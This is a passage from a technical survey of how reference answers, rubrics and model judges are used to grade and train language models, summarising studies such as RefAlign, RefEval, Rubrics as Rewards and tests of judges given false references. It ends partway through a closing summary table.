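Recall = (1/m) × Σⱼ maxᵢ (aᵢ · rⱼ)

Here r₁ to rₘ are the vectors of the reference's tokens, and the aᵢ are the vectors of the answer's tokens. Recall is high if the answer covers everything in the reference, even if it also contains other material. A negated sentence may still score well, since most of its tokens have close matches.

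In *Learning from Reference Answers*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a training method called RefAlign on BERTScore. They first checked whether BERTScore could identify good answers. On 600 prompts, BERTScore and a reward model based on Llama 2 7B each chose the best of several answers, and GPT-4o compared their picks. With answers from Zephyr 7B, BERTScore's pick won 23.8% of the time, the reward model's won 27.2%, and the rest were ties. Meteor, a measure closer to word overlap, did worse, winning 13.8% of the time to the reward model's 36.3%.

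RefAlign samples two answers to each prompt and gives each a reward of

R = (1 + 1/(C + length)) × recall

where C is a constant, set to 40 for general chat, and length is counted in tokens. The first factor is meant to favour shorter answers, but it is weak. It comes to 1.01 for an answer of 60 tokens and 1.0025 for one of 360. Training then subtracts the mean reward of the two answers from each. If they earned 0.70 and 0.62, the first gets +0.04 and becomes more likely, and the second gets −0.04 and becomes less likely.

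For general chat, Zhao and colleagues used UltraFeedback prompts and references from Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the students on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with a baseline's. Llama 3 8B Instruct started with a length-corrected win rate of 26.0%. SFT on the references raised it to 32.5% and RefAlign to 38.9%. DPO reached 40.3%, and SimPO, a variant of DPO, reached 44.7%, but both depended on a reward model trained on human preferences.

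Without the length correction, RefAlign beat SimPO by 47.0% to 40.5%. Its answers were about a third longer than SimPO's, as one would expect from a reward that measures coverage and hardly penalises additions.

Better references made a large difference in a separate experiment on safety. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with RefAlign and compared its answers to 83 harmful requests with those of Beaver-v3.0, which had been through three rounds of RLHF. GPT-4o rated the RefAlign model's answer less harmful 48.2% of the time when Llama 3.3 70B had written the references, but only 14.5% of the time when the references came from the original dataset, where some were poor.

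RefAlign can also train a student to report its confidence. The student gets an extra reward when its more confident answer is also the one closer to the reference. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this reduced the average gap between Llama 2 7B's stated confidence and its accuracy from 0.63 to 0.02. An earlier method that uses a reward model reduced it to 0.19, but did better than RefAlign on Mistral 7B.

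Similarity rewards take little compute and don't require a judge that understands the question. But they work poorly for prompts with many good answers, because a good answer may look nothing like the reference. Shi and colleagues got a better student by training with a judge that was given the reference than by training with BERTScore.

### Telling the judge how to use the reference

Shi and colleagues wrote two prompts for judges that have a reference answer. With RefMatch, the judge picks whichever answer is closer to the reference in content and style, so it works as a more sophisticated similarity measure. With RefEval, the judge picks the answer that follows the user's instruction better, and the prompt explains how to use the reference. The judge should check facts against it, especially numbers, study how it meets the request, and disfavor content that goes beyond it. That last rule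 could count against a student that adds a correct warning the teacher left out.

The researchers tested these prompts on 11 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using five datasets in which people had marked the better of two answers. They ran every comparison with the answers in both orders and averaged the accuracy. GPT-4o wrote the references.

| Prompt | Reference | Average accuracy |
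|---|---|---|
| Explain first, then choose | None | 71.2% |
| Plain comparison | None | 72.3% |
| Plain comparison with a reference | Written by the judge | 73.3% |
| The researchers' own reference-free prompt | None | 73.7% |
| Plain comparison with a reference | Written by GPT-4o | 74.0% |
| RefMatch | Written by GPT-4o | 77.7% |
| RefEval | Written by GPT-4o | 79.1% |

RefEval raised the judge's accuracy by 6.8 points, from 72.3% to 79.1%. Better prompt wording accounted for 1.4 of those points, before the judge saw any reference. When the judge was given GPT-4o's reference with a prompt that barely explained how to use it, accuracy reached only 74.0%, about five points below RefEval with the same reference.

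The wording may account for an even larger share of the gain. The paper also reports accuracy for each judge, which averages 72.0% for the plain prompt, 75.8% for the reference-free prompt and 80.0% for RefEval. These averages differ slightly from the ones above, and based on them, the wording would account for nearly half of the gain.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Reference-free prompt | RefEval |
|---|---|---|---|
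| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 81.5% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.8% | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.1% | 72.3% | 77.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.0% | 61.2% | 69.6% |

Weak judges gained the most from RefEval. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose 23 points to 69.6%, from below the 50% expected from random guessing, although 14 of those points came from better prompt wording. Strong judges gained little. The paper's table shows Qwen 2.5 14B doing slightly worse with RefEval than with the reference-free prompt, which contradicts the claim in its appendix that RefEval improved on the reference-free prompts for every judge.

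Reference answers helped most on pairs where the worse answer looked better. On LLMBar-Adversarial, a dataset built to contain such pairs, average accuracy rose from 67.8% with the reference-free prompt to 74.9% with RefEval. Agreement between judges also rose, from 76.6% to 81.4%.

A judge as good as the teacher may gain little from the teacher's references. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 86.9% with the plain prompt to 87.6% with references it had written itself. After people corrected some of its references for the adversarial dataset, its accuracy there rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. The benefit of a reference seems to depend on whether it contains something the judge would otherwise have missed. Even references from Tulu 2 7B, a small and older model, raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 80.3% to 83.4%.

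The judge can also compare the same pair several times, each time with a reference from a different model, with the final verdict decided by majority vote. This added less than a point and multiplied the number of calls, so the money is probably better spent on judging each pair in both orders.

All of these judges date from 2024. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues, cites a finding that models that reason at length before answering are about ten points more accurate as judges. Such a judge may need the reference less for arithmetic and more for facts it never learned.

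### When the judge answers first

A project without a stronger teacher can have the judge write its own reference answer, a method Bao and colleagues call self-reference. Their judge, a Llama 2 chat model, first answers the user's question itself. It then receives the two student answers and a single principle, which is to pick "the choice that does the best for humanity". It criticises each student answer against its own answer, then picks one.

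With a 13-billion-parameter judge, reward models trained on these choices agreed with human labels 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the prompting method of Lee and colleagues. Lee and colleagues' method reached 79.5% with a 70-billion-parameter judge, so self-reference made up for most of a fivefold difference in size. Self-reference also reduced position bias towards the first answer, from 51.2% to 43.3% of helpfulness pairs for the 13-billion model and from 82.3% to 63.7% for the 7-billion model. But the share of pairs on which the 7-billion model failed to give a readable verdict rose from 13.8% to 20.9%.

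The critiques and the voting contributed to these results too. When Shi and colleagues tested something closer to self-reference alone, accuracy rose only one point over the plain prompt. The small gain makes sense, because writing an answer first can help a judge model use information it already has but can't supply a missing fact.

### Turning the reference into a rubric

The fourth way to use a reference is to have a model break it down into a rubric of criteria before grading starts, so that the judge needs only the rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues did this in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts.

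GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, the scientific ones. Each received the question and a reference answer, with instructions to write between 7 and 20 criteria that a non-expert could check without looking anything up. The rubrics came out near the lower limit, at 7.5 criteria on average. Every criterion belongs to one of four categories:

- Essential: facts or safety checks without which the answer is invalid.
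- Important: key reasoning and completeness.
- Optional: useful extras and good style.
- Pitfall: common mistakes that the answer should avoid.

One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The reference answer gives a full correction of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (a unit of chemical amount) but recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting too fast is risky. Both the formula and the figure of 150 became essential criteria in the rubric, so if either had been wrong, correct answers would have scored lower.

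The rubric writer also adds criteria of its own. For a question about boric acid, the reference is one sentence saying that the acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene, but the rubric has seven criteria. One of them requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers" that o3-mini copied from the question.

Gunjal and colleagues combined the criteria in two ways. In the explicit version, the judge decides separately whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula adds up the results:

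r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

The score c for each criterion is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The weights w are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which count as met when the answer avoids the mistake. In the implicit version, the judge reads the answer and the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

The student was Qwen2.5-7B, a model that had only been pre-trained. It wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, then made the answers that scored above the average for their prompt more likely and the others less likely. Training ran for 300 steps on eight high-end GPUs.

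The implicit version did best. Compared with training on plain ratings from 1 to 10, it improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. These are relative gains, and the baseline judge had neither a rubric nor a reference. A further experiment separates the two. Gunjal and colleagues trained students on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

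| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating without reference or rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against the reference | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written from the reference | 35.9% |

Showing the judge the reference improved the result by 7.8 points, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2, so a reference and a simple prompt were enough to get about two thirds of the improvement. A rubric written without the reference was only slightly better than the reference without a rubric. Model-written rubrics compared well with human-written ones if the model had seen the reference.

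The rubrics' category labels and pitfalls mattered less than expected. In a separate set of runs, removing the labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls had no effect. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Using the same four general criteria for every prompt, such as correctness and conciseness, did worse than using rubrics written for each question.

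Rubrics also made small judges more useful. With Qwen 7B as the judge, the student scored 26.7% when the judge had a rubric and 22.0% when it did not. With the larger Qwen 14B, the two scores were almost equal.

GPT-4o-mini graded the students both in training and on HealthBench, which may have inflated their gain on that test. The gain was much smaller on the multiple-choice test, which does not have this problem. Jayalath and colleagues also used the same model to grade both training and testing in their health tests.

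### What makes a rubric good

A careless rubric may be worse than none. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, had GPT-4o pick the better of two answers on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with rubrics it had written from the prompts alone. When it was given eight sample answers before writing the rubric, its accuracy rose to 66.8%.

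An automatic procedure then refines the rubrics. If more than two of the eight sample answers meet a criterion, a model splits it into narrower ones, since a criterion that most answers meet does little to separate them. For example, "mentions risks" might become "mentions the kidneys" and "mentions blood pressure". The procedure drops criteria that duplicate others or favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and it stops after rejecting 15 proposals. Accuracy with the refined rubrics reached 73.3%.

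The last step adjusts the weights so that overlapping criteria don't count twice. Shen and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong verdict has an upper limit, which falls as the following ratio rises:

(total signal)² / (variance of the total error)

If two equally weighted criteria each have signal μ and error variance σ², and their errors have correlation ρ, the ratio of squared signal to error variance for the combined score is 2μ²/(σ²(1 + ρ)). Adding the second criterion therefore doubles the ratio when the errors are independent (ρ = 0) and leaves it unchanged when they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1).

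A polished rubric can still omit the most important criterion. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers, many of them chosen because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Model judges picked the better answer about 58% of the time when they wrote their own rubrics, and did about 27 percentage points better with rubrics written by people. The models were good at turning explicit instructions into criteria but often missed unstated requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. Similarly, a model could easily write a rubric for the ibuprofen question that never mentions dehydration.

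Longer lists of criteria don't solve this. Most of the human rubrics in that benchmark have four to six criteria, while *Rubricon* compared six automatic methods on it and five averaged between 17 and 21. *RubricRAG* (2026) also found model-written rubrics generic and underspecified. Showing the model human rubrics for similar questions improved its rubrics but made them more repetitive.

Human-written rubrics are not always the best, however. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) built rubrics by pooling the contents of several reports on the same question. These rubrics won 70% of their matches against other rubrics, while human-written ones won 28%. The reports, like the sample answers Shen and colleagues used, probably contained points that nobody would think of from the question alone. A project that samples eight answers from its teacher already has a pool it could use to build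 rubrics this way.

The wording of a rubric can also influence the judge's verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that verdicts on HealthBench may be partly predictable from the text of the criteria alone, without the answer. One way to look for this is to find criteria that nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail, and read the judge's reasons for a few of them.

### Grading the five answers

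Suppose a judge compares the five ibuprofen answers using RefEval and the reference answer from the previous section. It judges each of the ten pairs in both orders, which takes 20 calls. C wins all its comparisons, A loses all of its comparisons, and B and E both beat D. When the judge compares B with E, it picks whichever comes first, so each wins once. Every answer appears in eight comparisons, and its win rate is its number of wins divided by eight.

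The teacher has also turned the reference into a short rubric, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used:

1. Warns that the combination can strain the kidneys (essential, 1.0).
2. Says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure or weaken lisinopril (essential, 1.0).
3. Distinguishes occasional from regular use (important, 0.7).
4. Names people at higher risk (important, 0.7).
5. Suggests an alternative such as paracetamol (optional, 0.3).
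6. Avoids calling the combination safe for everyone (pitfall, 0.9).

The weights add up to 4.6. B meets criteria 2, 3 and 6, so its score is (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9)/4.6 = 0.57.

| Answer | Wins out of 8 | Win rate | Criteria met | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.00 | None | 0.00 |
| B | 5 | 0.63 | 2, 3, 6 | 0.57 |
| C | 8 | 1.00 | All | 1.00 |
| D | 2 | 0.25 | 1, 6 | 0.41 |
| E | 5 | 0.63 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 0.70 |

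Both methods rank C first and A last, so they would give the same preference pair for DPO. B and E tie in the comparisons, but E scores higher on the rubric because it mentions the kidneys, even though it doesn't answer whether a single dose is all right.

D's score of 0.41 is generous for an answer that wrongly forbids even one tablet, because no criterion covers that mistake. The teacher could add an essential criterion that the answer must allow most healthy adults an occasional dose. The weights would then add up to 5.6, and D would fall to 0.34. B would rise to 0.64 and overtake E, which would drop to 0.57. But B meets the new criterion and criterion 3 with almost the same words, so part of its lead would come from counting one point twice.

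## Where the teacher's grades can be trusted

A rubric score of 0.57 for an ibuprofen answer is informative only if the judge checked the criteria correctly. Judges' accuracy depends heavily on the task. The same model may grade sums reliably against an answer key but do little better than chance at choosing between two research proposals, and its grades will look equally precise in both cases.

### Questions with one correct answer

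After discarding the ambiguous cases from the 1,200 answers that their analysts had marked, Krumdick and colleagues asked five models to grade the remaining 1,036. To compare the judges with the analysts, they used Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two graders would reach by luck:

κ = 1 − (1 − pₒ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the judge and the analysts agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of answers and chance alone would give 50%, κ is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

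GPT-4o's results, when it graded one answer at a time, were as follows:

| Reference shown to GPT-4o | All questions | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Written by a person | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

GPT-4o's grades were only a little better than chance on questions it had answered wrongly itself. Giving it a reference answer it had written hardly helped, since that answer was wrong too. With a human reference answer, it graded responses to these questions about as well as responses to the others.

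The overall κ of 0.48 hides this weakness, partly because GPT-4o had answered 139 of the 200 questions correctly, so the hard ones carry less weight in it. It is also higher than both of the figures it combines, 0.46 and 0.21, which can happen because κ is not an average. A judge that passes most answers to easy questions and fails most answers to hard ones will agree with people fairly often overall, even if it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Preference training needs a judge that can make this distinction, because each pair contains two answers to one prompt.

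Krumdick and colleagues also tested this ability directly, using 604 pairs that each contained a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. GPT-4o's κ was 0.47 without a reference, 0.64 with its own and 0.85 with a human one. On questions it had answered correctly, its own reference raised κ from 0.51 to 0.78. On questions it had not, κ fell from 0.28 to 0.14, although the margins of error are wide enough that this could be chance. Having the judge answer first therefore seems to help mainly where the judge was already fairly reliable.

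Good references help a lot, but they don't fully make up for a weak judge. According to the paper's abstract, a weak judge with good references agrees with people better than a strong judge with references written by a model. This was true when the judges graded one answer at a time, where Qwen 2.5 7B with human references scored 0.63 and GPT-4o with its own scored 0.52. When they compared pairs of answers, GPT-4o scored higher, with 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

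Fortunately, people don't have to write the references themselves. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the researchers compared several kinds of reference:

| Reference | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| The answer to an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| A human reference edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The difference between the first two rows is not statistically significant, so checking a teacher's answers may be enough. Leaving errors unchecked can do harm, since a wrong reference (last row) was much worse than none. The faulty references in MT-Bench are therefore a real problem.

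Similarity measures did badly on these questions, which makes sense because a solution with one wrong sign shares nearly all its words with the correct one. Picking the answer closer to the human reference gave a κ of 0.02 with BLEU and 0.38 with the best text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into a vector. Model judges given a human reference scored between 0.50 and 0.87.

All of these judges are old, and most of the questions concern finance. A current model would answer more of them correctly and so have fewer blind spots, but it probably still has some among questions that are hard for it. One way to find them is to have the judge answer each prompt and compare its answer with a checked reference. If its answer to the ibuprofen question doesn't mention the kidneys, its grades on that prompt should be trusted less unless it is given the reference.

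### When the judge rejects the reference

A reference helps only if the judge uses it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing the references for short factual questions with false ones. Each judge then graded two answers, one that matched the false reference and one that was true. The task was to grade by the reference, so the judge should have passed the first answer and failed the second.

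Some of the false references were random. One named Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. Others were plausible, such as one stating that Iceland consists of glaciers instead of volcanoes. The table shows each judge's accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, first with the true reference and then with the false one.

| Judge | Random false reference | Plausible false reference |
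|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% → 56.7% | 98.7% → 82.3% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 99.1% → 54.7% | 93.6% → 77.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B, with reasoning | 98.3% → 58.3% | 97.3% → 86.9% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen 3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

GPT-4o scored 49.8%, close to what guessing would give, because it marked most answers as wrong. When the reference was random, it failed 86% of the answers that matched the reference and 85.5% of the true answers. The small Qwen model with reasoning made the opposite mistake. It correctly passed 93% of the matching answers, but it also passed 76% of the true ones.

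The judges could follow a reference, since their accuracy barely dropped when the replacement was their own mistaken answer to the question. Accuracy dropped more when the false answer was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and more for settled facts than for facts that change often. These results suggest that judges override a reference when it contradicts something they learned firmly in training.

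This looks more like a weakness of particular models than the "fundamental limitation" of model judges that Lee, Hwang and colleagues describe. They conclude that all the judges they tested suffered substantial drops, but the largest drop for GPT-5, the strongest model tested, was 2.8 percentage points in eight comparisons, which covered both kinds of false reference on four datasets. Qwen 3 30B lost 49.3 points on the random SciQ references without reasoning but only 13.8 with it. Reasoning alone isn't enough, since the 4-billion-parameter version still lost 40.0 points with it.

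The paper's argument that prompting can't solve the problem is also based on GPT-4o alone. An explicit instruction to use only the reference reduced that model's drop on the random SciQ references from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason before the verdict increased the drop to 66.2. GPT-4o was not trained to reason at length, so these results are weak evidence about judges that are.

Krumdick and colleagues found instead that judges followed wrong references too readily, but their references were quite different. They made small changes to full worked solutions, so the result still looked competent, while many of the false references that judges rejected in the findings above were absurd. Whether judges accept a wrong reference seems to depend on how plausible it is, and a good teacher's mistakes are usually plausible.

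It isn't clear that a judge used for alignment should always follow the reference. Doing so would pass the teacher's errors on to the student, but a judge that overrides the reference could mark the student down for correctly citing a drug warning issued after the judge was trained. A reasonable compromise is to have the judge grade by the reference and separately flag likely errors in it. People can then check the flagged prompts, which should be a small share if the references are good.

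### Answers that must respect a source or instructions

Many answers are right or wrong only in relation to something else, such as a document to summarise or a company's rules for its chatbot. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026), Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak of the company Hosho tested what a judge of such answers needs to see. Their measurements are more useful than the theory behind their predictions, a theory of regulation from cybernetics. Most of the quantitative predictions failed. Of the 81 specific predictions tested, 32 met the threshold set in advance and 50 went in the expected direction. They reported the failures openly, but they recorded the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they were made.

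In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant that had retrieved three passages replied that they did not contain the answer. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When given the passages too, the judge found that the first one listed a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Even a more capable judge could not have found the mistake from the reply alone, because the same reply would be correct if the passages lacked the answer.

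Kumar and colleagues compared three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone, so chance is 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. A project would therefore do much better to give the cheapest judge the documents than to pay 10 to 17 times as much for the most expensive judge without them.

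The judge can work with only the relevant parts of a source. In a test on answers based on retrieved passages, the most relevant 11% of the text preserved 98% of the judge's ability to find errors. Adding ten irrelevant documents to the right source reduced that ability by only two to five percentage points. The wrong source did more harm, increasing false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, while the right source reduced them to 7.5. For the ibuprofen question, the judge should see the drug interaction sections of the product information for both medicines. Giving it a leaflet about another drug would probably be worse than giving it no source.

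Missing information matters even more when a model acts on the judge's feedback. Kumar and colleagues used IFEval, a set of prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length. Two open models answered the prompts, received a critique from a judge and revised their answers. A program then counted how many requirements the revised answers met, so a judge's bias could not affect the final score.

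| Feedback given to the model | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| None (the original answers) | 84% |
| A critique from a judge that saw only the answer | 70% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| An exact list of the failed requirements | 90% |

Revising with the judge's critique made the answers worse than the originals, and worse than revisions made without any critique. Further rounds made them worse still. This is probably because a judge that can't see the requirements still finds things to criticise, so the model changes parts that were already right.

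This judge did not see the user's prompt, and few real judges see so little. In an exploratory test, though, a judge that saw the prompt without its detailed requirements did nearly as much damage. On a question-answering task, a judge that saw the question but not the source also made the answers worse. On arithmetic problems, the loss was small and could be noise. Seeing most of the requirements was nearly as good as seeing them all. In a smaller run, the share of requirements met fell by 12.0 points when the judge saw none of them, rose by 4.2 when it saw 63%, and rose by 4.8 when it saw them all.

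When developers give the teacher a system prompt and delete it afterwards, they therefore still need to show it to the judge, even though the student no longer sees it. Otherwise the judge may penalise the behaviour the prompt was meant to produce.

### Questions with many acceptable answers

A reference shows the judge one good answer. That is very useful if there is only one, but can mislead if there are many. Kumar and colleagues compared the two cases using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The first task was to spot wrong answers to factual questions from HaluEval, and the second was to spot false sentences in news summaries from a dataset called FRANK. Balanced accuracy was as follows:

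| What the judge saw besides the answer and any question | Factual questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| A correct reference | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| The source | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| The source and the reference | 0.903 | 0.618 |

For factual questions, the reference helped the judge even more than the source did. Part of this advantage is trivial, because a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to recognise. But the judge also found slightly more of the wrong answers with the reference (88.2%) than with the source (85.0%).

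For judging summaries, a human-written reference summary was useless on its own, and adding it to the source article made the judge worse. The judge flagged 31% of the correct sentences as false when it had only the article, and 70% when it also had the reference. Two good summaries of the same article often include different details, and the judge seems to have treated any detail missing from the reference as an error, even though the detail was in the article. The result comes from one judge and one dataset, but repeated runs gave nearly the same numbers.

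A reference can help a judge choose between two open-ended answers and still be a poor checklist of everything an answer may contain. RefEval, the prompt that raised judges' agreement with people to 79.1% on mostly open-ended requests, has the judge compare two answers. If both differ from the reference, the penalties may largely cancel out. When a judge looks for errors in a single answer, there is no second answer to offset the penalties. RefEval's explanation of how to use the reference may also help.

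The ibuprofen question needs both kinds of grading. The effect on the kidneys leaves little room for disagreement, so the judge can check that part against a reference. But an answer might reasonably suggest a cold pack instead of paracetamol, and the judge shouldn't mark it down just because the teacher's answer doesn't mention one.

Judging what people will enjoy reading is even harder. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. Vote counts depend heavily on how many people see a question, so they ranked each answer only against others to the same question and sorted the answers into four levels of engagement. They then asked models to write answers for each level and compared these with the real ones.

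When the models wrote for higher engagement, they added more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation, a tendency the researchers call "logic overbinding". Among real answers, explicit reasoning was weakly associated with lower engagement, while emotional appeal and memorable phrasing were more strongly associated with higher engagement.

They also trained a simple predictor to recognise the intended engagement level of the models' answers, then applied it to real ones. Its predictions should have matched readers' votes if the models' more engaging answers resembled the ones real readers prefer, but the correlation was slightly negative for all four model families, from −0.04 for Llama to −0.10 for GPT. Showing the models a real answer from the target level raised the correlations only to between 0.07 and 0.16.

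Developers shouldn't necessarily train on votes, because popular answers can be wrong. A memorable answer about ibuprofen is no use if it omits the risk to the kidneys. The experiment also measured how models write when they aim for engagement, which may differ from how they grade. Still, a teacher with these habits could easily reward a student for explaining too much. In a separate test, the researchers had a model remove over-explained passages from generated answers while keeping the facts and the point of view. People preferred the revised answers to real ones from the websites 67.4% of the time. A project that cares about style should therefore ask its own readers which answers they prefer.

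### Expert judgement

In fields such as law, experts grade by both written rules and professional judgement. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) examines where models can match these experts. Three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam, using the same questions, reference answers and official grading rules.

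The rules made clear how to grade ten of the answers, and the models and examiners scored them similarly. The other five answered a question about when a company is bound by its director's actions. Some of these reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case, and the rules don't cover that situation. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave 1 or 2.

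Of the 26 models, 22 graded these answers roughly as the two more lenient examiners did. Three fell between the lenient examiners and the strict one, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, though not consistently. This made the models look more reliable than the examiners. Across all 15 answers, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that resembles kappa but works for any number of graders, was 0.77 for a panel of three leading models and 0.36 for the examiners.

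Those figures show that models tend to resolve an ambiguity in the same way, not that they were better graders. A vote among several models can therefore produce a confident verdict on a question that divides experts. The sample is very small, with one strict examiner and one disputed question, and the leniency of two examiners doesn't prove that leniency is right. But the mechanism is plausible, and choosing the judge that agrees best with the average expert would strengthen the effect, because that choice favours the majority's reading.

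Answer B to the ibuprofen question raises a similar problem, because its advice is sound but it never mentions the kidneys. One pharmacist might consider it good but incomplete, and another might fail it for leaving out a safety warning. Grades from a panel of model judges would probably reflect only one of these views, and readers would not see that there was a choice to make. The people who write the rubric should decide how serious the omission is before grading starts.

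Another legal test was more discouraging. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish open model the official exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides public procurement disputes. The models did well enough on the multiple-choice part, but none passed the written part, which required a full legal judgment. Grades from model judges also often differed from those of the official committee. The multiple-choice results alone would have been misleading. These models are now well over a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

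Research proposals are even harder to grade, because there is no official answer and even experts often disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Reliable preferences were hard to obtain. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, and other researchers agreed with their initial preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

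The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. Agreement rose to 68% for revised preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept only such preferences and required a difference of at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree with these labels 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

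Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Nearly all the others scored within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general agentic tasks at the time. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the researchers.

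Some causes of the errors can be identified. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to the prompt behind each proposal, although they were told not to focus on how well the proposal answered it. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, so its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a prompt right. Removing the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. This bias may well affect other kinds of grading, since developers train models to follow instructions closely.

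Fable 5's score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, an online forum, objected that the researchers and the model both had too little to work with. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The objection is fair if the test is meant to measure the best that models or people can do. It is less of a problem when grading thousands of training answers, because the judge will rarely get more time.

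Two other benchmarks found weaknesses in how models judge research. In *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 12 leading models assessed whether the methods in 1,099 real machine-learning proposals were sound, and were persistently too optimistic. In *rTaste* (2026), agents read a new paper, proposed five cheap follow-up experiments and chose among them. Agents based on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote most of the original proposals, but the agents were worse at judging their proposals than at writing them. *rTaste* found no evidence that an agent's choice was better than the first experiment it had written.

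That last finding is a warning for any project in which the teacher both writes reference answers and assigns grades. The quality of its answers is weak evidence of how well it grades, at least where nobody can check the result.

### What to show the judge

The reliability figures below come from different measures and different judges, so they aren't comparable between rows.

| Task | What the judge must be shown | Expected reliability |
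|---|---|---|
| Questions with one correct answer | A reference that someone has checked | High for a strong judge. Without a reference, close to chance on questions the judge can't answer |
| Facts that have changed since the judge's training | An up-to-date reference and an instruction to grade by it | High for GPT-5, poor for many older or smaller judges |
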